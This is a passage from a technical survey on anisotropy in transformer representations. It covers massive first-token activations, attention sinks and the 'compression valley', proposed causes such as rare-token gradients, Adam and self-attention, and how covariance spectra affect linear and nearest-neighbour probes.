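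To see the size of the effect, suppose a prompt has 200 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. The first vector's length varies, and the other 199 have length 1. The table uses eigenvalues computed without centring the vectors, as in the two entropy studies.

| Length of the first token | Top direction's share | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10 | 33% | 64 |
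| 100 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 1.003 |

The effective rank falls from 200 to almost 1, even though 199 of the 200 vectors are unchanged. As in LLaMA2-7B, subtracting the mean would barely raise it. The average cosine stays at 0 in every row, so a plot of it would not show the drop.

Real tokens aren't at right angles, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a more general bound. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The top eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of vectors, is the largest sum of squared projections that any single direction can achieve. The first token's own direction is one candidate. The first token contributes $M$ along it, and each other token contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle to the first. If $\alpha$ is the average of those squared cosines, weighted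 by squared length, then

$$\lambda_1 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

A large $M$ alone can push the top share towards 1, even when $\alpha = 0$. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equals the measured value and $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$, so the dominant direction is approximately the direction of the first token's representation.

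Entropy also tends to fall at the layers where the first token's vector grows longer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school maths problems through six decoders with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Code, web text and harder maths gave very similar curves.

Decoders differ in how the first token's representation ends up longer than the others. In Gemma 7B, all token representations start out long, and the model shortens the later ones instead of lengthening the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that these activations build up in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B.

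### Attention sinks

The same token, the first in the prompt, also receives most of the attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count an attention head as a sink if the tokens of a prompt give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. In the middle layers of many decoders, nearly all heads meet this criterion. The vector that a head copies from the first token is close to zero, so a head can add almost nothing to the hidden states by attending mainly to that token.

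To test whether the massive activation causes both the drop in entropy and the attention sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The norm of that token's representation then stayed within twice that of the others. Normalised entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the fraction of heads with sinks fell from 0.85–1 to zero. The evidence is stronger for the effect on entropy, because in some models the sinks remained after the deletion had removed the drop in entropy.

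The deletion also changes everything the later layers compute, so it can't show whether the remaining tokens were compressed in the intact model. A simpler check would leave the model unchanged and drop the first token's row before computing the entropy. In the 200-token example, that would restore the effective rank to 199.

The name "compression valley" is misleading, because low entropy caused by one token is no evidence that the model has discarded information about the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that embedding tasks work best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth because the representations there are compressed. So far, the main evidence for this connection is that the layers that work best for embedding tasks overlap in depth with the valley.

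### A peak in intrinsic dimension at similar depths

The intrinsic dimension of hidden states, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbours, peaks in the middle layers, where entropy dips. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension and found this peak in every transformer it analysed. The peak was much lower on random text and absent in untrained models. Roughly speaking, representations did poorly on tests of syntax and meaning before the peak and fairly well after it.

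Intrinsic dimension can rise while entropy falls because intrinsic dimension depends only on nearby points. The estimator that Razzhigaev and colleagues use compares each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and second nearest, $r_2$. If the points locally fill $D$ dimensions evenly, the fraction of points for which $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ is $\mu^{-D}$. The second neighbour is therefore at least 10% further away than the first for 39% of points in ten dimensions, but for only 0.9% in fifty.

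One enormous first token changes only one of the hundreds of ratios used to estimate intrinsic dimension, so it hardly affects the estimate, even though it can account for nearly all of the variance. The two results are therefore compatible, and the peak in intrinsic dimension is further reason to doubt that the valley compresses ordinary tokens. The peak doesn't show that the spectrum of these tokens is flat, because a curved or stretched cloud can also have a high intrinsic dimension.

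### Feed-forward activations show the reverse pattern

For two decoders and one encoder, Bernas and colleagues report effective ranks that look like the opposite of Razzhigaev and colleagues' result. The table gives the values for the earliest and latest groups of training checkpoints.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M (decoder) | 142 → 128 | 261 → 204 | 4.4 → 2.2 |
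| SmolLM2-360M (decoder) | 119 → 88 | 235 → 214 | 30.5 → 1.9 |
| EuroBERT-210M (encoder) | 167 → 197 | 164 → 7.2 | 211 → 119 |

In the decoders, effective rank is highest in the middle layer and collapses in the last layer. In EuroBERT, it collapses in the middle layer, falling from 164 in the first group of checkpoints (steps 10,000 to 60,000) to 19 in the second and 3 in the third.

Bernas and colleagues pooled the activations of the feed-forward blocks over a sample of Wikipedia text, while the other studies used hidden states. They then approximated each activation vector as a nonnegative weighted sum of a limited set of "concept" vectors and computed the effective rank in that concept space. They cite Roy and Vetterli's definition but don't specify whether they applied it to eigenvalues or singular values. Their absolute values therefore aren't comparable with effective ranks from other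 papers, although the difference between 204 and 2.2 is too large to be explained by the choice of eigenvalues or singular values alone.

Pythia-410M appears in both literatures. Its middle hidden states are close to rank one in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' measurements, while its middle feed-forward activations have an effective rank above 200. These results can both be true because the massive activation added by an early block dominates the hidden states of every middle layer, even if the feed-forward blocks in those layers produce varied outputs of ordinary size.

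The same reasoning may explain the collapse in the last layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a few late blocks cancel the massive values. To do this, a block must produce an equally large vector of the opposite sign at the first token, and that vector would dominate the block's own spectrum. This explanation is a guess, and it holds only if the cancellation happens in the feed-forward block of the layer that Bernas and colleagues measured. Their own interpretation is that the model contracts its representations to make a prediction.

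The EuroBERT result doesn't fit the flatter profile that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in encoders, but they tested older encoders and used hidden states. Computing both scores on EuroBERT's hidden states would show whether the results really conflict.

### Expansion and compression during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured checkpoints saved during training. In BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the top direction's share of the variance grew consistently and then levelled off. In the six decoders they followed, intrinsic dimension averaged over layers rose sharply at first and later declined. The turning point did not coincide with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, the initial period in which the training steps gradually get larger.

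Other evidence on the later decline is mixed. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found that intrinsic dimension generally grew in all layers over training, and that the middle-layer peak emerged during this time. In Bernas and colleagues' feed-forward data for Pythia-410M, a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension fell between the earliest and latest checkpoints, from 52 to 45 in the first layer, 76 to 68 in the middle and 16 to 12 in the last. The same estimate rose from 55 to 68 in EuroBERT's first layer.

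Massive activations appear very early in training. In Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's large norm, the attention sinks and the dip in entropy all appeared together by about step 1,000 of 143,000 and then persisted. They tested only one prompt, but the first token's behaviour hardly depends on the text. The early appearance of massive activations could account for part of the growth that Razzhigaev and colleagues saw in the top direction's share of the variance.

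Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, avoid the first token altogether. They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models and kept only the last token's hidden state. Their main score is an effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues, although they call it RankMe. While the training loss fell steadily, the effective rank of the last layer went through three phases:

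- **Warm-up.** As the learning rate ramps up, the representations quickly collapse onto a few directions. The models' outputs at this stage are repetitive and ignore the context.
- **Entropy-seeking.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold. The models' predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
- **Compression-seeking.** The effective rank falls again and the power-law exponent rises. Accuracy on factual questions, which had been low, improves mostly in this phase.

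Intermediate layers went through the same phases. The OLMo-2 7B model may begin another round of expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than three phases. Li and colleagues stress that the links between these phases and the models' abilities are correlations.

Training after the main run changes the spectrum again. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, through three further stages. Effective rank rose as the model learned to imitate example answers and then to learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On a set of competition maths problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate when it had 16 attempts per problem but lowered it when it had 256, which is consistent with its answers having become less varied.

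Two models with the same loss can have different covariance spectra, so loss alone doesn't determine how anisotropic a checkpoint will be. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained small decoders with different batch sizes (the number of sequences processed before each weight update) until all had reached the same loss. The covariance spectra of the final-layer hidden states varied systematically with batch size, and much less with random seed.

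### Which depth profile holds up

The steady rise in anisotropy with depth is the least robust result. It appears in average cosine similarity but not in IsoScore or the top direction's share of variance, and subtracting the mean would remove most of it. Even cosine similarity doesn't rise steadily in every newer model. In Gemma 3, it drops sharply at the last layer.

The middle-layer peak in decoders is much more robust. Razzhigaev and colleagues found it by measuring the top direction's share of variance in centred data, and Skean and colleagues found it by measuring entropy in uncentred data. It appears in many model families and several kinds of text, but its height depends on text length as well as on the model. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 98% of the total squared length in a text of 200 tokens and 71% in a text of 4,096.

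The bound, the deletion experiment and the intrinsic-dimension results all suggest that most of the peak would disappear if the first token of each text were excluded. Some models also have massive activations at the first full stop or line break, so a fair test would exclude those tokens too. Repeating the existing measurements without the tokens that have massive activations would show whether ordinary tokens are more anisotropic in the middle layers than elsewhere, which is still unknown.

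## Why transformers become anisotropic

Researchers have proposed four main causes of anisotropy in transformers. Two concern the output vectors (the rows of the unembedding matrix), and two concern the hidden states. The experiments behind the four proposals also measured different things.

| Proposed cause | Where it acts | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Output vectors | Partition score |
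| The Adam optimiser | Output vectors | Partition score, length of the mean |
| Self-attention | Hidden states, queries and keys | Average cosine |
| Updates concentrated by frequent tokens | Hidden states and the weights that multiply them | Gradient energy, IsoScore\* of the gradients |

In a model with tied embeddings, the output vectors are also the input embeddings, so anything that shifts them also shifts the hidden states at layer 0.

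### How the softmax pushes rare tokens

Let $w_k$ be the output vector of token $k$, $h$ the last hidden state, and $t$ the correct next token. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -w_t^\top h + \log\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h).$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $w_k$ gives $p_k h$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to token $k$. The first term contributes $-h$, but only for the correct token. So

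$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = p_k\,h \quad (k\neq t), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = -(1-p_t)\,h .$$

Gradient descent moves the correct token's vector towards $h$ and every other token's vector away from $h$ in proportion to that other token's probability.

Early in training, the pushes on a rare token far outweigh the pulls. An untrained model with 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 0.00002. If a token occurs once in ten million positions, the total push on it is about 200 times the total pull. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, argue that rare tokens therefore drift together. Nearly every hidden state in the training data pushes all the rare tokens, so they receive almost the same pushes. If the hidden states have mean $m$, the average push on each token points roughly along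 $-m$.

This drift is partly useful. Most language models have no separate bias for each token, so moving a token's vector in the direction opposite the mean hidden state is a simple way to make the token improbable in every context. Once the predicted probability matches the token's real frequency, the pushes and pulls on its vector have equal total weight.

Gao and colleagues consider the extreme case of a token that never occurs. They prove that if some direction $v$ has a negative inner product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the token's vector grows without limit along $v$. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

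Layer normalisation makes this condition likely. It first turns a hidden state into numbers $z_i$ that sum to zero, and then outputs $h_i = g_i z_i + b_i$ with a learned factor and bias for each coordinate. Dividing by $g_i$ and summing gives

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i},$$

which is the same number for every input. Unless that number is zero, all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Llama models use a simpler normalisation with no bias and no subtraction of the coordinates' average, so this argument doesn't cover them.

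Gao and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the loss, the best vector for a token that occurs in a small fraction of sentences lies close to the best vector for the sentences without it. Any two rare tokens are both absent from most sentences, so their vectors should end up close together.

Their evidence came from an English–German translation model with tied tables, where almost every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine. This confirms the shift but not its cause. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the cause by intervening in training. They trained a six-layer decoder on Wikipedia text and froze the vectors of the rarest 20% of tokens at their initial values. The partition score rose from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary and from 0.426 to 0.840 for the frequent tokens alone. However, perplexity on the rare tokens worsened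 from 814 to 3,018.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the rare tokens' gradient one at a time. Removing the part from contexts where the correct token was rare left the score at 0.317, close to the baseline. The part from contexts with a non-rare correct token caused the low score. In a further experiment, a training method that mainly weakens this second part raised the partition score from 0.377 to 0.813 and left overall perplexity at 15.51. These results are good evidence that the rare-token gradient contributes to the drift, at least in small models, but they don't explain why the mean of the whole vocabulary moves.

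### Why Adam moves the mean

Summed over the vocabulary, the softmax gradients cancel:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \Big(\sum_k p_k - 1\Big)h = 0 .$$

The pull on the correct token exactly balances the pushes on all the others. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it leaves the mean output vector where it started, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Adding momentum doesn't change this. Rare tokens can still move along $-m$, but the frequent ones must then move the other way, which stretches the cloud without shifting its mean.

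Language models usually train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. The averages $\hat m$ still sum to zero over the vocabulary, but after division by different values of $\sqrt{\hat v}$ they generally don't.

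Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that $\hat v$ is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, with linear fits explaining 85% of its variance on average. The step size per unit of gradient is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies in the ratio 100 : 25 : 1 and predicted probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. Plain gradient descent moves their vectors by $0.3h$, $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$ times the learning rate, which sum to zero. Adam would divide these steps by 10, 5 and 1, up to a common factor, giving $0.03h$, $-0.04h$ and $-0.1h$, which sum to $-0.11h$.

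This shift does not affect the loss, because it changes every token's score by the same amount and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk built Coupled Adam to test this explanation. It replaces each token's $\hat v$ with the average over the vocabulary, so that all tokens share one step size per coordinate. They applied it only to the embeddings. The smaller experiments used GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, trained on 5 to 20 billion tokens, with three runs per setting. The larger ones used models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens, with one run per setting. All the models had tied input and output embeddings. The table gives some of the results and $e^{-\lVert\mu\rVert}$, the partition score that an isotropic Gaussian cloud with the same mean would get under the usual eigenvector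 approximation.

| Model and training tokens | Optimiser for embeddings | Length of mean | $e^{-\lVert\mu\rVert}$ | Partition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5 billion | Adam | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 125M, 20 billion | Adam | 2.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 125M, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 125M, 20 billion | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | Adam | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
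| 2.6B, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Coupled Adam removed nearly all of the drift in the small models and about half of it in the largest. The cancellation argument covers only gradients from the output side, but when the input and output embeddings share a table, the input side contributes gradients too. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this explains the remaining drift, but they didn't train an untied model to check.

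The partition scores are close to what the mean alone predicts, so they provide little information about the covariance. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is more informative. For the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, it was about 59 with Coupled Adam and 14 with gradient descent. Both sets of embeddings have a mean near zero, so the covariance probably accounts for most of each ratio. A ratio of 59 means the largest eigenvalue is about 3,500 times the smallest. Adam's per-token scaling is a well-supported cause of the shifted mean, but removing that scaling doesn't produce a flat spectrum.

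Coupled Adam also made little difference to the largest models' predictions. The 2.6-billion-parameter model's loss was slightly higher after 52 billion tokens (2.273 with Coupled Adam, 2.257 without) and practically equal after 210 billion (2.129 and 2.131).

Token frequency and Adam can't fully explain anisotropy, even in the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues trained all their models with the same kind of loss on the same corpus, and the matrix's effective rank still varied widely with batch size and weight decay.

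### Self-attention and the hidden states

A shared drift of the output vectors doesn't directly push the hidden states anywhere. The gradient on the last hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_t ,$$

and adding the same vector to every $w_j$ leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1. Anisotropic hidden states therefore need another explanation, except for whatever enters at layer 0 through a tied table.

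Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, looked for a cause in the architecture. If rare tokens were the only cause, transformers that work on characters or bytes should be far less anisotropic. They measured the average cosine between hidden states in four families of such models, and all of them had high values in at least one layer. Models that both take in and predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5, tended to have higher values than those that predict words or word pieces.

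The same held for other kinds of data. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image transformers had high values in at least one layer, while most of the convolutional image networks had values near zero. Batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean, might explain the low values in the convolutional networks, but ConvNeXt doesn't use it and was isotropic too.

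Self-attention evidently doesn't raise the average cosine in every network, and the image results also include the first counterexamples. The transformer MiT had an average cosine near zero, and the plain vision transformer ViT had low values in all its layers. CvT, one of the isotropic networks classed as convolutional, is a hybrid that also uses self-attention.

Godey and colleagues also checked whether layers with a longer mean vector had a higher average cosine. In several models, including HuBERT and one version of Whisper, they found no significant correlation and concluded that drift doesn't explain all of the anisotropy. This inference is weak because a layer can have a long mean and a low average cosine if its points are also widely spread.

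One experiment separated the effect of the architecture from that of training by passing random sequences of 512 vectors through a single untrained BERT block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever shared offset was added to the inputs. This is probably because untrained attention gives all positions nearly equal weight, so each position receives almost the same average vector and the positions become more similar.

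When the added offset was large, the attention weights also became sharper, with each position concentrating on fewer others. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), Godey and colleagues looked for the same link during training. An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each position, and position $i$ attends to position $j$ according to $q_i^\top k_j$. Across saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the mean query and mean key drifted along a common line, mostly in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Their inner product grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues propose that training favours sharp attention and that drifting queries and keys make it easier to produce.

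The mechanism needs some correction. Write $q_i = \bar q + a_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + b_j$, where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the means. Then

$$q_i^\top k_j = \bar q^\top\bar k + a_i^\top\bar k + \bar q^\top b_j + a_i^\top b_j .$$

The softmax compares the keys $j$ for a fixed query $i$, so the two terms without a $j$ cancel. The mean key therefore has no effect on attention, and a large product of the two means can't sharpen it. A large mean query can sharpen attention through $\bar q^\top b_j$, which raises the scores of the same keys at every position. Attention sinks have this pattern. The drift of the queries may well be useful to the model, but the drift of the keys needs another explanation. Godey and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

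### The Pythia exception

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models are isotropic. These models use self-attention and learned to predict tokens with the usual skewed frequencies, so neither self-attention nor skewed token frequencies are enough to make the hidden states anisotropic in Machina and Mercer's sense. They also followed Pythia checkpoints through training and found that anisotropy did not develop as the earlier theories had predicted.

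Machina and Mercer define isotropy as an even distribution around the origin. Kulkarni and colleagues list the partition score and average cosine as the measures used in this debate, and Godey and colleagues use average cosine for all their comparisons between models. Both scores depend heavily on the mean, so the finding doesn't conflict with the massive first-token activations in Pythia's middle layers, which barely affect average cosine.

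Machina and Mercer trace the result to the final layer normalisation, which is optimised for isotropy in the large Pythia models. This layer outputs $h_i = g_i z_i + b_i$, so training could give the hidden states mean zero by setting the bias $b_i$ to $-g_i$ times the average of $z_i$. If the mean is zero, the origin lies inside their convex hull, and no direction has a negative inner product with all of them. Gao and colleagues' argument about tokens that never occur then no longer applies.

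Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that Machina and Mercer attribute Pythia's isotropy to its untied embedding tables, an explanation Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk consider consistent with their own account of Adam. Untying keeps the drift of the output vectors out of the input table, but it wouldn't stop the output vectors from drifting, since their gradients still come from the same softmax. Comparing the average cosines for both of Pythia's tables with those for its last hidden states would show how much of Pythia's isotropy untying explains.

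### Updates that favour a few directions

Bernas and colleagues propose a cause that concerns the covariance more directly. They start by observing that frequent tokens' embeddings move less between training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the correlation between a token's log frequency and its average distance from its own mean position was about −0.5. The correlation was weaker in two EuroBERT models, at about −0.2 and 0.1.

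Suppose that, near a given token, representations lie close to a smooth curved surface. A small displacement along the surface has a tangent part, in the plane touching the surface at the starting point, and a normal part, at right angles to that plane. For displacements of size $t$, the normal part shrinks like $t^2$. On the curve $y = x^2/2$, for example, the point at $x = 0.1$ is only 0.005 away from the tangent at the origin.

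A linear layer's weight gradient is the error signal times the layer's input, so it has the same imbalance. Updates along normal directions are smaller than those along tangent directions by a factor of order $t$, which is small for frequent tokens. After each update the layer responds more strongly to the tangent directions, which strengthens later gradients along them. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop concentrates variance in a few directions, mainly early in training.

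The measurements track how embeddings move during training, whereas the gradient argument depends on how representations are spread around a centre at a given time. The two may be related, but the measurements don't show that they are.

They tested the prediction on ten models, five of them from the Pythia and SmolLM2 families and the others including two EuroBERT models and OLMo-1B. For each layer and a set of chosen tokens, they ran a principal component analysis on activations from the first 30% of training and took the top directions as a stand-in for the tangent plane. They then computed the gradient matrix

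$$B = \sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j-\mu)^\top ,$$

where $x_j$ is the layer's input at position $j$ and $\delta_j$ the error signal at its output. The energy of a direction $v$ is $\lVert Bv\rVert^2$. They compared the energy per dimension in the top directions with that in an equally large set of directions at right angles to them.

Early in training, the top directions usually had at least ten times the energy of the comparison set, and in some early layers they had thousands of times as much. This ratio was often lower in the last 30% of training. It fell from 21 to 2.3 in the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M and from 59 to 22 in the middle layer of OLMo-1B.

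A second test removed the top directions from the gradients and recomputed IsoScore\*. The score rose by 24% and 16% in the same two layers early in training, but by only about 2% in each late in training. Removing the comparison directions changed the score by less than half a percent.

The energy test is less demanding than it looks. Since $Bv = \sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j-\mu)^\top v$, even error signals that were noise unrelated to the inputs would give each direction an expected energy proportional to the inputs' variance along it. Bernas and colleagues chose the top directions for their high variance, so we would expect a ratio well above 1 with or without curvature or frequent tokens. The results show that gradients concentrate where the representations already vary most, which is the feedback step of the argument, but not what started the concentration. Dividing each energy by the inputs'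 variance in the same direction would be a stricter test, and repeating the training on text with more even token frequencies would test the role of frequency.

Bernas and colleagues also believe that early training sets the anisotropy and later updates mostly preserve it. The three phases that Li and colleagues found make this doubtful for the last token's hidden state, whose effective rank still changed greatly after the warm-up.

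## What a flat spectrum does for a linear readout

With plenty of training examples, no penalty on its weights, and enough time to finish training, a linear probe can make the same predictions whether the covariance spectrum is flat or very steep. The spectrum matters when one of these conditions fails, or when the readout compares distances instead of learning weights.

### Invariance under linear maps

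A linear probe can undo any invertible linear map $A$ of the representations by adjusting its weights, so a probe on $x$ and a probe on $Ax$ can compute the same set of functions. Training finds the function with the lowest loss on the training examples. If the loss depends only on the predictions, as squared error and cross-entropy do, and only one function minimizes it, both probes learn that function and make the same predictions on new inputs.

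A suitable $A$ can produce any spectrum with the same rank. Whitening is one example. If the columns of $V$ are the principal directions and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, then $A = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top$ gives

$$A\Sigma A^\top = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top\,(V\Lambda V^\top)\,V\Lambda^{-1/2} = I .$$

Multiplying the whitened coordinates by any positive numbers then gives whatever spectrum one likes. So for an unpenalised probe with a unique solution, the only thing in the spectrum that matters is the rank. A cloud with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.001 serves such a probe as well as its whitened version does. If the last eigenvalue drops to zero, no linear map can bring that direction back. (Two encoders with the same rank can still differ in accuracy, because they may encode different things.)

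When the representation has more dimensions than there are training examples, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, so the best function isn't unique. The training method determines which of them is found, and the result depends on the spectrum. For instance, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest of these vectors, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes. Cross-entropy has a similar problem when a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss.

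### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

Ridge regression penalises long weight vectors. It minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (y_j - w^\top x_j)^2 + \kappa\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty breaks the invariance, because directions with little variance need large weights.

To see by how much, suppose the data are centred and the labels follow $y_j = \beta^\top x_j + \varepsilon_j$, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In the coordinates given by the principal directions, the problem splits into $d$ separate ones, with the solutions

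$$\hat w_i = \frac{\lambda_i\beta_i + e_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad e_i = \frac1n\sum_j x_{ji}\,\varepsilon_j .$$

The noise term $e_i$ has variance $\sigma^2\lambda_i/n$. Subtracting $\beta_i$ gives the error in the weight,

$$\hat w_i - \beta_i = \frac{-\kappa\beta_i + e_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

An error in weight $i$ changes the predictions in proportion to the spread of the data along direction $i$, so its average squared effect is the squared weight error times $\lambda_i$. Write $s_i = \lambda_i\beta_i^2$ for the signal variance, the part of the label's variance that comes from direction $i$. The expected prediction error from that direction is

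$$s_i\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2 .$$

The first term is the bias, the signal that the penalty makes the probe miss. The second is the variance, the label noise that the probe fits by mistake. In a direction with $\lambda_i$ much larger than $\kappa$, the probe catches nearly all the signal and picks up the full noise error of $\sigma^2/n$. In a direction with $\lambda_i$ much smaller than $\kappa$, it ignores both. (The formula measures the error at the training inputs, against the true signal. Errors at new inputs are somewhat larger.)

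This example compares two clouds in two dimensions, each with ten training examples, noise variance 1 and total signal variance 1. One cloud has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, and the other has 1 and 1. The table shows the total error with no penalty, with $\kappa = 0.1$, and with the $\kappa$ that minimizes the error in each case.

| Eigenvalues | Signal lies in | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 | Best κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
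| 1.9 and 0.1 | the strong direction | 0.200 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | the weak direction | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.190 |
| 1 and 1 | either direction | 0.200 | 0.174 | 0.167 |

Without a penalty, the spectrum makes no difference. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a flat spectrum limits the worst-case error when the task is unknown. Its error is 0.174 whichever direction the signal lies in, while the stretched cloud's error is 0.118 if the signal lies in the strong direction and 0.365 if it lies in the weak one. If the signal is spread over both directions, the stretched cloud does better as long as less than about 23% of the signal variance is in the weak direction.

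When the signal lies in the weak direction, most of the extra error relative to the flat cloud comes from a badly chosen $\kappa$. Lowering $\kappa$ to about 0.01 cuts the error from 0.365 to 0.190, not far above the flat cloud's 0.167.

The effect is stronger in high dimensions. Suppose a cloud in 768 dimensions has ten eigenvalues of 10 and 758 of 0.001, and there are 7,680 training examples. If the signal lies in the ten strong directions, $\kappa = 0.1$ gives an error of 0.0014, because the penalty suppresses the noise from all the other directions. With a flat cloud, the error is at least 0.091 for any $\kappa$, since the probe has to treat all 768 directions alike. If the signal is spread over the weak directions of the steep cloud, $\kappa = 0.1$ misses 98% of it, but the best $\kappa$ again gives an error of 0.091. With a well-chosen penalty, then, the steep spectrum does almost as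 well as the flat one when the signal lies in the weak directions, and much better when it lies in the strong ones. Choosing the penalty well requires labelled data to test it on, so the protection a flat spectrum gives is most useful to someone with few labels or a default penalty they don't intend to change.

### Training speed, rounding and distances

Gradient descent fits strong directions first. On squared error with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining weight error in direction $i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, so after $t$ steps from zero the probe has learned a fraction

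$$1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$$

of the right weight. Training is stable only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_1$, so the largest eigenvalue limits the speed at which the smallest direction can learn. With $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$, a flat cloud needs a single step. The cloud with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 needs 86 steps to learn 99% of the weight in its weak direction. With eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.001 the number is about 460,000, and few people would wait that long for a probe.

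Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty with $\kappa \approx 1/(\eta t)$. A long mean vector also slows training unless you subtract it, because it adds a large eigenvalue to the matrix whose largest eigenvalue limits the step size.

Rounding errors can hide weak directions too. 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits. Solving least squares through the covariance matrix can lose about as many digits as its condition number has zeros, which is five for the four-eigenvalue cloud. Using the singular values of the data table loses about half as many. Arputharaj and colleagues found that the condition number was related to the accuracy of linear probes fitted by least squares, but the relation vanished when they used a nearest-neighbour readout. They concluded that the relation came from the solver rather than from the information in the representations.

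A nearest-neighbour readout, which predicts a label from the labels of nearby points, has no weights to compensate for a stretched cloud. The expected squared distance between two random points is $2\sum_i\lambda_i$, so each direction contributes in proportion to its variance. In the cloud with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the strong direction supplies 95% of the squared distance. If the label depends on the weak direction, the nearest neighbours are mostly the wrong ones for any reasonable number of examples.

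### The LeJEPA theorem

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that representations should be Gaussian as well as isotropic. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn without labels by predicting the representation of one view of an image, such as a crop, from another view. Their method adds a term called SIGReg to the training loss to push the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution. They justify this target with two lemmas about linear probes and a theorem about nonlinear ones.

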